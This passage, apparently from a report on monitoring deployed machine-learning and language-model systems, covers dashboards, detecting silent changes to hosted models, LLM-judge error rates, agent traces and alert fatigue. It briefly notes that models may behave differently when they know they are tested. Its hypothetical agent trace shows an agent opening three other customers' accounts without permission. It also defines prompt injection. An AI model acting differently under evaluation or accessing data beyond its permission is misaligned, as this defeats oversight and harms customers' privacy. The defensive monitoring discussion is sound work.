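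Observation without a control group is enough to support some claims. If an input is missing from 40% of requests, an engineer repairs the feed, and the values return within the hour, the repair was almost certainly the cause. Observation is also enough to count alerts, measure how long people take to respond, and prove that a kind of fault exists. It is much weaker evidence for a gradual improvement in revenue or patients' health, because both have many causes.

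Large companies could measure the value of a repair by experiment. LinkedIn, for example, often runs several versions of a model at the same time, and it could split traffic at random between the repaired version and the faulty one and compare the results. The value of the monitor is usually smaller than that of the repair, because someone might have found the fault later without it. If a fault causes 20 errors a week, and an alert reveals it after one week when a quarterly scorecard would have taken 13, the alert prevents 12 × 20 = 240 errors. Counting every error the fault could have caused over a year would overstate this as more than 1,000.

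A company with 250 models could measure that difference directly by switching on a new monitor for a randomly chosen half and comparing how quickly teams find and fix faults in each half. Serious faults are rare, so the trial might have to last many months. The company would also need an independent way to find faults in both halves, or the monitored half would appear to have more faults because more of them were detected.

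A smaller operator can plant its own faults. Naveed and colleagues recommend this to test whether a monitoring system can identify the component where a fault began. The lender could run a day's applications through a copy of its loan model, with half the credit histories converted from months to years. It could then check whether an alert reaches the engineer and how long she takes to trace it to the bureau. Because the lender knows which faults it planted, it can count the ones nobody found.

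## Evidence from deployed language models and agents

The lender can plant faults in its loan model because it runs the model itself. The language model behind its chatbot runs on another company's computers, so the lender sees only its requests, the answers and the bill.

### What a usage dashboard records

Snowflake's *AI Governance* describes a dashboard that the company offers as a preview feature. The dashboard covers Cortex Code, a coding assistant, and Cortex Agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as querying a company's data. An administrator picks a window of 7, 30 or 90 days, and the dashboard's cards show figures for that period. A second tab lists what each agent has accessed and who has changed it.

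| Field | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | How many people used the product? | Whether it helped them |
| Invocations | How many requests did they make? | Whether they asked again because the first answer was wrong |
| Tokens | How much text did the model process? | Whether longer answers were better |
| Billed credits | What did Cortex Code cost? | Whether the work was worth the money |
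| Most-used models | Which language models handled the requests? | Whether a model changed behind its name |
| Usage by client | Did requests come from the web page, the desktop app or the command line? | Whether the right person sent them |
| Agents accessing sensitive data | Which agents touched data marked as sensitive? | Whether they needed it |
| Changelog | Who changed an agent, when and how? | Whether its answers got worse |

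The cards do not include failed requests or user ratings, both of which appear on the lender's hypothetical dashboard. Failed requests show whether the service responded, and ratings show whether the customers who rated an answer liked it.

None of these fields shows whether an answer was right, because the dashboard records the request, tokens and cost in the same way for right and wrong answers. Snowflake has a separate tool for examining a single agent's conversations, but an administrator still has to know which ones to open.

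*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Snowflake's cards mostly concern operations, security and compliance, and none covers functionality.

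### How a hosted model can change

A customer's program sends each request to a model by name, through an interface (API). The provider decides which model receives the request and with what settings, so the answers can change even when the customer's code doesn't.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the documentation and contracts of six companies that serve language models. These companies sometimes change only the systems around a model. OpenAI says in its documentation that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, and that this can alter the same model's output. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back online on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but did not alter the model itself.

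Providers also reassign existing model names to different models. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Programs that used the older name still got answers, but nothing in the answers showed that a newer model had produced them. Customers can reduce this risk by choosing a dated version that the provider intends to keep fixed. Even Anthropic's promise about such versions, which is the firmest, does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

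Providers usually give some warning before they withdraw a model altogether.

| Company | Notice promised for standard models | Notice in a recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months, for a GPT-4.1 version |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months, for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months, for a Mistral Large version |
| Together AI, which hosts other companies' models | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is on record, for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
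| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The promises appear in documentation that the providers can edit, and none of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same. The UK government's presumption that a service pauses after a supplier changes its model therefore works only if the operator hears about the change or detects it.

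### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Concern about changing models became widespread after *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. One test asked whether a number was prime and told the model to reason step by step. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

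When asked whether a number was prime, the June version of GPT-4 skipped the reasoning and nearly always answered no. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. On a usage dashboard, this would have looked like an improvement because token use and cost fell.

The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study confused capability (what a model can do) with behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. The essay reported a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, in which the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It argued that neither version did the calculation. It also objected that the study's coding test marked the June version down for adding text around its code,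 without checking whether the code was correct.

The accuracy figures above come from a revised version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The two groups chose their composites differently, so the figures do not settle the dispute. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that identified those by their last digit and called everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as the March GPT-4. The essay's test set excluded composites with a factor below 30, so this shortcut would not have worked on it. The match shows that a model can score 84% without testing for primes, though it does not prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut.

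Changed behaviour can harm an operator as much as lost capability. If the lender's software accepts only a bare "yes" or "no" and the model starts to add an explanation, the software may fail even though the model is as capable as before. The essay acknowledges this. The study is weaker evidence of undeclared changes, because OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate, dated versions. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

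### Detecting a change from outside

Rerunning a large test every day is expensive for an operator. Answers also vary even when nobody has changed anything, so a test for changes needs a baseline for this ordinary variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the variation by running each combination of prompt and model 20 or 30 times.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some providers return the highest of these probabilities on request. The researchers repeatedly send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and average the logarithm of each token's probability. They then compare the averages from two periods. To check whether a difference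 could be due to chance, they shuffle the readings between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original one.

The method had an AUC of 0.915 for telling 290 altered copies of five small models from the originals, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the new method and $332 with the algebra questions.

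The researchers then checked 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and all but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The 37 are therefore unexplained shifts in output, not confirmed changes. The count probably omits many small shifts, because the researchers flagged a reading only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The method also requires the provider to return probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

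Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts to which two replies are almost equally likely, and set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero. At zero temperature, a model usually gives the same reply every time, but when two replies are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences between runs can change which one it gives. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and it then gives one reply consistently.

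Suppose an operator has five such prompts, each with two equally likely replies, and sends each prompt three times a day. If the model has not changed, the chance that all three replies to a given prompt match is 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. The chance that they match for all five prompts on the same day is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If a change breaks all five ties, so that each prompt always gets the same one of its two replies, the replies match for all five prompts every day.

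The researchers monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Two others might be related to a similar notice, and the rest are unconfirmed. The study covered inexpensive endpoints on which the researchers had found at least one suitable prompt, so eight in 53 is not a reliable estimate of how often the most widely used models change. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

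Both tests can detect a single extra training step, so an alarm is not evidence that the answers have got worse. Drift tests on very large samples have a similar problem. An operator can treat an alarm as a reason to rerun its own accuracy and security tests.

A provider could also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a way to detect this for open-weight models. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how improbable each of the provider's answers is. Honest providers may use different settings, which makes the whole batch more or less probable, so the method adjusts for that before counting the answers that still look very improbable.

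On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. At that rate, a customer who ran the test weekly would get three or four false alarms a year. The researchers also tested mixtures in which 10% of the answers came from other models. With 200 requests, the test detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But in one set-up, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. The researchers created the mixtures themselves, so the results do not show how often providers mix in answers from other models.

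A provider can also serve a compressed copy of the right model, which stores its numbers less precisely. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows how much detection depends on the test prompt. The number of requests an auditor needs is

ln(1/*d*) ÷ (*s* × *q*),

where *d* is the accepted chance of missing the compressed copy, *s* is the share of requests it handles, and *q* is how often its reply gives it away. In a test on one small model, the best prompt had a *q* of 42%. If the copy handles 10% of requests and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it, the audit needs about 3.0 ÷ 0.042, or 72 requests. Another prompt had a *q* of only 6%, barely above its false-alarm rate of about 5%, so it was no use.

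*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. Ordinary prompts are harder to single out. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to features of a model's writing, such as word count and the share of long words. If the lender applied this test to live conversations, a change in customers' questions could also trigger an alarm, so it would do better to send a fixed set of questions that look like real ones.

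### Whether old test results still apply

Facchini also tested whether a fairness result still holds when a customer keeps using the same model name. Models had to decide how much to invest in a start-up, and only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent 5,400 requests to a dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and repeated them, word for word, a year later.

The test measured nine effects, such as the extra money for founders from elite universities. Together, they changed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005), but no single change was significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The elite-university effect, for example, fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. This is moderate evidence that the model's pattern of preferences changed, but it does not show which preference changed.

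Chauvin et al. found no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints in their study of probabilities. This is compatible with Facchini's finding, because their monitoring took place in 2025 and covered only the first few months of the year Facchini studied.

Replacing a model can reduce bias on one measure while increasing it on another. DeepSeek's older model in the study funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400. A scorecard that tracked only the amount would have shown an improvement despite the larger gap in funding rates.

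Other test results do not transfer well between releases either. *The Moving Target* (2026) ran the same 200 questions about trustworthiness on successive releases from four families of open models, and scores changed by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points between releases. The paper recommends putting the exact version and test date on the model card and retesting each new release.

An average score can also miss changes that break a customer's software. In a small manual test of several Anthropic models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its output in extra data fields. A program that reads such output could fail even if the content is correct. One database function passed its tests on one day and failed a test the next. The paper presents this as a sign of a silent change by the provider, but ordinary variation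 between runs could explain a single failure equally well.

### How much an LLM judge gets wrong

Staff can read a few hundred of a chatbot's answers each month, but not all of them. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's outputs. The operator gives it the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and a grading instruction, often with a correct answer for comparison.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes one such method, which uses two prompts. They present the material in different orders because the order can influence the grade. Each prompt yields a grade of 0, 2 or 4 points. The software divides each grade by 4 and averages the results, so grades of 4 and 2 give (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

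Even a fairly accurate judge raises mostly false alarms when bad answers are rare. If 1% of 10,000 answers are bad, a judge that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will flag 90 bad answers and 495 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers, or about 15%, are bad. The judge is still useful for choosing which answers staff should read, because only 1% of answers picked at random would be bad.

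The flag rate is much less useful as a dashboard figure. It is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate of bad answers. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the flag rate would rise only to 6.7%, and chance alone often causes a change that large in a sample of 400 answers.

An operator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them, as with the fraud filter in an earlier section: (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 1%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the judge actually flags 4% of good answers and the operator assumes 5%, the formula gives a negative share of bad answers.

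Measured error rates vary widely. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human labels for 292 attempts to reconcile conflicting edits to computer programs. The judge accepted no bad attempts but recognised only 64.6% of the acceptable ones, and its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that about 111 attempts were bad and 181 were acceptable, and that the judge rejected 64 of the acceptable ones.

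A strict judge was a sensible choice for the paper's purpose, which was to avoid overstating how well models did. But if the lender used a judge with those error rates to monitor its 10,000 answers, the judge would flag all 100 bad answers and about 3,500 good ones, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. It might also miss some bad answers, since a version of the judge accepted two of the four bad ones in a separate check on 20 cases.

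*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a judge that compared short answers with reference answers. In a sample of 100 verdicts, 98.89% of the answers the judge approved were correct, and it approved every correct answer. Those percentages are consistent with 90 approvals, one of them mistaken, which means the sample contained only 11 wrong answers. The judge missed one of the 11, but with so few cases, its true miss rate could be between almost zero and about 40%.

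*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and found that automatic grades for legal writing differed substantially from those of human examiners.

All three tests used prepared tasks, not live traffic. *RAGAL* (2026) comes closer to everyday use, describing a support assistant at a government agency. A judge compares the assistant's answers with how staff resolved closed support tickets. The developers use average results for each application to guide decisions, but a person must confirm an individual verdict before anyone edits the assistant's documents because of it. This precaution is sensible, but averages can also be wrong if the judge repeats the same kind of mistake.

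Naveed and colleagues found that evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from grey literature and vendors' claims, so an operator should measure how well its own judge works. A random sample would contain too few bad answers to show how many the judge misses. The lender can therefore add 100 answers that staff know to be wrong, such as promises of a free payment holiday, and count how many the judge flags.

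It should keep those graded answers and rerun them regularly, because the judge may itself be a hosted model. If the provider changes the judge, the chatbot's scores could change even though the chatbot has not.

### Finding patterns in conversations

A judge checks for faults that someone has described in advance. Operators can also group conversations by subject to find uses and problems they did not expect. Anthropic's Clio system, presented in 2024, does this. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details, and software groups similar summaries. The model then gives each group a title and description. To protect privacy, analysts see the groups and their sizes but not the conversations, and the system leaves out groups below a minimum size. Anthropic has since used Clio to study which work tasks people bring to its models.

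For the lender, such a system might show that 300 customers asked about payment holidays last week when almost none had the week before. The lender could then check the chatbot's answers on that subject. The system could also find many accounts sending almost identical requests that would look harmless individually.

The system is unlikely to show an isolated dangerous conversation because it has a minimum group size. Its summaries can also omit important details. If the chatbot gives the wrong fee in an otherwise ordinary answer, a summary such as "customer asks about overdraft fees" will not reveal the mistake.

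Grouping also cannot determine what a user intends. Suppose 50 people ask how to change the phone number on an account. Most have a new phone, but one has stolen a customer's password and wants to receive her security codes. If their messages are identical, the lender cannot tell them apart from the text alone and would need other evidence, such as a login from a new device followed by a large transfer.

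### What an agent's final answer can hide

The lender might let its chatbot view and change customer accounts, which would make the chatbot an agent. A trace records each step an agent takes, including every call to a tool such as a database. Suppose a logged-in customer asks for her balance, and the trace shows the following.

| Step | Action | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for her surname | Her account number was already available |
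| 2 | Opens three other customers' accounts | Reads private data without permission |
| 3 | Opens her account | None |
| 4 | Requests her balance four times | Adds cost and delay |
| 5 | Replies with the correct balance | None |

The customer is satisfied, and a judge given only the reply gives it the top score. A card like Snowflake's would list the agent as having accessed sensitive data, but it would also do so when the agent behaves properly, because the job requires account data.

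Naveed and colleagues list other problems that monitoring only the final response can miss, including endless loops, invalid instructions to a tool and partly completed tasks. For example, the agent may tell a customer that it has changed her address although the database rejected the update, so the lender has to check the database as well as the response.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of ten steps is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 9.6% of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰) contain at least one wrong step. Many of those runs may still end with the right answer, so the error rate for final answers can be far lower than the share of runs with a wrong step.

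Simple rules can catch some of these errors without an LLM judge. The lender's software could block an agent from opening any account that does not belong to the logged-in customer, and alert an engineer when an agent repeats the same call more than three times. Staff would still need to review a sample of permitted actions, such as agreeing to a refund, because it is hard to write a rule that tests whether they were wise.

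Traces also help find the cause of a wrong answer. If the chatbot quotes an old fee, the trace can show whether it retrieved an outdated document or misread a current one.

RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* recommends keeping such logs to detect misuse as well as faults. It points readers to more than a dozen monitoring products but gives no figures on how much misuse they catch. Logs also create a privacy risk, because a full trace of the balance request would contain data about four customers. The lender should limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

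### Security signals in usage data

Usage data can reveal an attack in progress. Suppose a thief steals the key that the lender's software uses to pay for its language model. The chatbot's 6,150 daily requests cost $185, or about 3 cents each. If the thief sends 20,000 requests of similar size overnight, the extra requests add about $600. The day's spending is then more than four times the usual $177, so even a simple alert on cost would catch the attack.

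A thief who spends slowly is harder to notice. Sending 200 requests a day would cost about $6, less than the $8 by which the chatbot's spending exceeded its average on 14 July. The lender has a better chance of noticing the theft if it breaks usage down by key, client or model. For example, if its chatbot uses only one model, a single request to another model is suspicious however little it costs.

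If a company's employee removes the instruction that stops an agent from discussing other customers' accounts, a log of configuration changes like Snowflake's shows who did it and when. The log covers only changes inside the company's own account, so it would not show a change that the model's provider made.

Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message or document that a model reads to make it do something its operator does not want. *You've Changed* reports that its comparison of writing features can detect subtle prompt injections. The method compares averages across whole samples of text, so it suits attacks that affect many answers. One hidden instruction in one conversation would barely change those averages.

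These signals cannot reveal a weakness before someone uses it. The lender's security test can, but only for attacks known at the time. Even a perfect result on all 200 messages would not show that the true failure rate is below 3/200, or 1.5%, because the usual calculation of that limit requires a random sample, and attackers choose the messages most likely to work.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, a concern Rao and colleagues raise about pre-release evaluations. The lender should rerun its attack messages whenever it detects a change in the hosted model and add new kinds of attack as they become known. It should also set a spending limit on each key, which would limit the loss if the key were stolen, even if nobody was watching the dashboard.

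## Experiments, interviews and surveys with the people who use them

A dashboard is useful only if it helps the people who read it make better decisions. Researchers have tested this much less often than they have tested detectors. Of the 78 approaches and tools in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, only two had a user study.

### Experiments on readers

One of the two is Panoptes, a language for specifying what a monitor should check, presented by Kourouklidis, Kolovos and colleagues (2023) in *A Domain-Specific Language for Monitoring ML Model Performance*. Its user study is therefore mainly evidence about how engineers set up monitors, not how anyone reads the results.

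The other comes from *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*, by Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues (2025), who work on tools for analysing AI agents. It was a survey, although the review counts it as a user study. The researchers asked practitioners about their experience, the difficulties of running agents and the gaps in current tools, to validate the arguments in their paper. The answers can show whether practitioners want better tools, but not whether a particular tool helps anyone find a fault sooner.

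Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing readers in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They studied charts that show how much each input influences a model's predictions. Microsoft's scorecard includes similar information, and Amazon's monitoring service bases alerts on it. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use such charts on a data set with common faults, such as missing values, and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists trusted the charts too much and that few could correctly describe what the charts showed. A risk committee would probably do no better, since data scientists work with models for a living.

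Studies of model cards have used less demanding measures. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues asked 30 people to think aloud while using standard or interactive cards. The comments can help a designer improve a card, but they do not show whether readers of the interactive version would choose a more suitable model.

*What's documented in AI?* reports a test in which researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately. The rise is hard to interpret as evidence of better decisions, because a good card should put off people for whom the model is unsuitable and so might reduce downloads.

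*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) tested AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers edit the messages agents send one another and rerun the conversation from that point. Six people each had 15 minutes to examine one failed run with the full tool and 15 minutes to examine another with a reduced version, which lacked the rerun feature and a chart comparing sessions. The order was randomised. The researchers recorded which errors people identified, how long they took to find a message to edit, and whether they liked being able to edit and rerun. The second part of the study, its main evaluation, examined how developers used and rated the tool.

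*DiLLS* (2026) describes a tool that summarises agents' behaviour in layers, from an overview down to the details of a single operation. In a study, twelve people each worked both with and without the tool. The researchers set out to measure whether the tool helped people identify failures more efficiently and made them more confident, and how much mental effort it took.

Efficiency is useful to measure. Confidence is harder to interpret, because the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied were confident in charts they had misunderstood. A tool that makes people more confident in wrong diagnoses would score well on this measure but do harm.

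With so few participants, only lopsided results mean much. If people have no real preference between two versions, at least five out of six will choose the same one 22% of the time. With 12 people, at least ten will agree by chance only 4% of the time.

The AGDebugger participants also started from runs that had already failed, whereas an engineer doing a routine check of a usage dashboard does not know whether there is a problem to find. Such experiments can therefore test diagnosis, but they provide little evidence about whether people notice a problem or escalate it.

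### Testing a committee's decisions

The lender could test its own readers more directly by showing its risk committee scorecards from invented quarters, some with a serious fault and some without, and asking each member whether they would carry on or escalate. Each member would see half the cases in one format, such as separate rows, and half in another, such as a single overall grade.

The healthy quarters matter as much as the faulty ones, because they show whether a reader who catches every fault is simply escalating everything. Suppose the results are as follows:

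| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty quarters escalated | 80% | 70% |
| Healthy quarters escalated | 60% | 20% |
| Correct decisions, if half of quarters are faulty | 60% | 75% |
| Correct decisions, if a tenth are faulty | 44% | 79% |

Readers of format A catch more faults but also escalate most healthy quarters. If ten of 100 quarters were faulty, the committee would miss two of them with format A and three with format B, but format A would cause 54 needless investigations instead of 18. Format A is the better choice only if missing one fault is worse than carrying out 36 needless investigations.

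Such a test needs little equipment, but studies involving people can be slow to arrange. At a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

### The NIST workshops

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 to find out what makes deployed AI systems hard to monitor. Rao and colleagues combined the participants' comments with excerpts from 87 papers in a report published in March 2026. The participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Attendance at the three events was 33, 26 and 157, a total of 216, although an appendix gives a total of more than 250.

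Many of these people study AI systems and do not necessarily run them. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers, and only about 42 said they deployed or distributed AI systems. Participants could choose more than one role.

Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts into the six categories of monitoring that Snowflake's dashboard only partly covers. The right-hand column gives one difficulty from each category.

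| Category | Question | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Operators lack baselines and reliable correct answers |
| Operations | Does the service run consistently? | Records are scattered across many components |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and can people understand the system? | Operators know little about who uses it and why |
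| Security | Can the system resist attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when someone monitors it |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system help people to flourish? | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest the subject may be underexplored, which is consistent with how few experiments there are on readers.

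Participants raised *missing baselines* under functionality. They asked whether anyone had established how well a system performed at the start, and wanted agreed limits on how far its performance could change before someone had to act. If the lender starts checking its chatbot's answers six months after launch and finds 94% correct, it cannot tell whether accuracy has fallen from 98% or was never higher.

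Scattered logs make it hard to reconstruct what happened. An answer from the lender's chatbot may involve the website, the software that finds documents, the hosted language model and the account database, each with its own log. If two components' clocks differ by three seconds, the answer may appear to come before the search that produced it. Naveed and colleagues recommend a shared identifier that follows each request through every component. An engineer can then collect all the records for one answer, provided the outside company hosting the model shares its own.

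User feedback is a poor sample of users' experience. One workshop participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and 20% of customers who receive a bad answer fill in the survey, compared with 2% of those who receive a good one. Then 34% of completed surveys will be about bad answers. If a shorter form doubles the response rate for good answers only, that figure will fall to 21%, and the dashboard will show a large improvement even though the chatbot's answers have not changed.

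Usage figures have a similar gap, because the company's dashboard does not count questions that staff ask through personal accounts, which they may still use even when they have access to an approved AI tool. A fall in usage could therefore mean that people no longer need help, or that they have found a tool they prefer.

Participants were also unsure what to do after finding an anomaly, and asked who was responsible for fixing a problem and who had the authority to act. Official escalation rules, such as the UK government's, specify some of this for the services they cover, but a private company may have to write its own.

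The workshops are good evidence that these difficulties exist, but they don't reliably show how common they are. NIST did not record the sessions, so the quotations come from the hosts' notes and the meeting chat. One person's remark could carry as much weight in the report as a complaint shared by half the participants.

### What practitioners report

Naveed and colleagues reviewed a larger body of reports from practitioners. It includes eight interview studies with 126 people in total, seven surveys with 720 respondents, two focus-group studies with 67 participants, and the NIST workshops. Two studies combined interviews with a survey and are counted under both, so the total is 16. The review lists 30 workshop participants, far fewer than NIST reports.

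The researchers then counted how many sources mentioned each difficulty, and how many offered something to address it.

| Difficulty | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the cause of a fault | 31 | A few |
| Organisation and skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between goals, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Poor alerts and thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Missing or late labels | 15 | 8 |
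| Telling real drift from ordinary variation | 9 | 18 |
| Results that are hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

Suppliers and researchers have put much effort into drift detection and clearer displays, but less into the two most often reported difficulties. In the right-hand column, a source counts as addressing a difficulty if it targets any part of it, whether or not the remedy works.

The middle column counts mentions in 94 sources, not practitioners. Most of the sources are suppliers' websites or papers about tools, and only about a third of the mentions come from studies of practitioners. Companies that sell fault-tracing software have a commercial reason to say that faults are hard to trace. The count also gives a survey of 91 people the same weight as a web page.

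Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. The respondents often struggled with declining performance, slow responses and security violations. They found monitoring tools hard to set up, especially the alert thresholds, and said monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue. They wanted software that could create monitors automatically and recommend fixes.

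Even with a random sample of 91 people, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. People who choose to answer a survey about monitoring probably differ from those who do not, and a larger sample would not remove that difference.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) provides more detail from fewer people. The researchers held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They asked participants to describe particular incidents, including how each problem was discovered and how the team found its cause, rather than to say which tools they liked.

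Data problems were the main type of fault in six of the seven sessions. Teams in six sessions tracked their models' predictions, but teams in only four tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses. Some teams excluded a small group of cases from the model's actions to see what would have happened otherwise. Others could not, because of regulation or the risk to the business.

Much of the checking was informal. In five sessions, teams relied on people who knew the business to judge whether outputs looked right. One practitioner said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." These colleagues can recognise a strange result that nobody thought to write a rule for, but the checking stops when they are away, and it leaves no record of what they consider normal.

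Leest and colleagues note that they recorded what participants said they did. They did not check these accounts against dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets. A participant who ignores most alerts may also hesitate to admit it in front of colleagues.

A more basic problem is that people can describe only the faults they noticed. If a company had 20 faults last year and found eight, its staff can explain how they found those eight and may honestly conclude that their monitoring works well. Interviews cannot uncover the other 12, which are the most important evidence about the monitoring.

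Leest and colleagues recruited volunteers through LinkedIn, online communities for machine-learning operations and their own contacts. Of the 37 participants, 17 were data scientists, 15 were machine-learning engineers, three were platform engineers and only two came from the business side. The study therefore provides little evidence about how managers and risk officers read a scorecard.

These studies also cannot independently confirm the review's conclusions. The survey of 91 people and the seven focus groups are among the review's 94 sources, and five of the review's authors carried out the survey.

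### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after receiving too many that did not matter. Participants in two of Leest and colleagues' seven sessions mentioned frequent false alarms. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, and some described having the same problem while on call.

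Part of the problem is a lack of time. Suppose an engineer receives ten alerts a day, needs 15 minutes to investigate each one, and has an hour to spare, so she can investigate four. If she cannot tell which alerts are serious, she will investigate, on average, 40% of the real faults her software detects. If the software detects 90% of faults, she will investigate only 36% of all faults.

If the company makes the monitor more sensitive, it might detect 95% of faults but send 20 alerts a day. The engineer can still investigate only four of those alerts, or a fifth, so she would investigate 19% of the faults, about half as many as before. Naveed and colleagues warn that more sensitive monitors often add to the manual work without improving the response, and this example shows how that can happen.

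The other part is lost trust. When a monitor's last 30 alerts were false, an engineer can reasonably expect the next one to be false too. She may then dismiss it even on a quiet day, and a new colleague may learn from her that nobody reads those alerts.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to computer alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same appointment, and acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. The researchers found no effect of general workload, which suggests that the alerts themselves were more of a problem than busy days.

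The result may not fully apply to engineers, who can often investigate an alert later, while a clinician has a patient in the room. Rejecting a reminder is not always a mistake, since some are irrelevant to the patient. But the study measured what clinicians did rather than how tired of alerts they said they were. An operator could also measure behavior by recording which alerts people open, how long they take and what they find.

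One team that Leest and colleagues studied reduced false alarms by requiring several signals to change together. For example, it treated a rise in missing values as important only if the model's predictions had shifted too. Suppose each signal gives a false alarm on 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. If the signals are independent, both will give one on the same day only about once a year.

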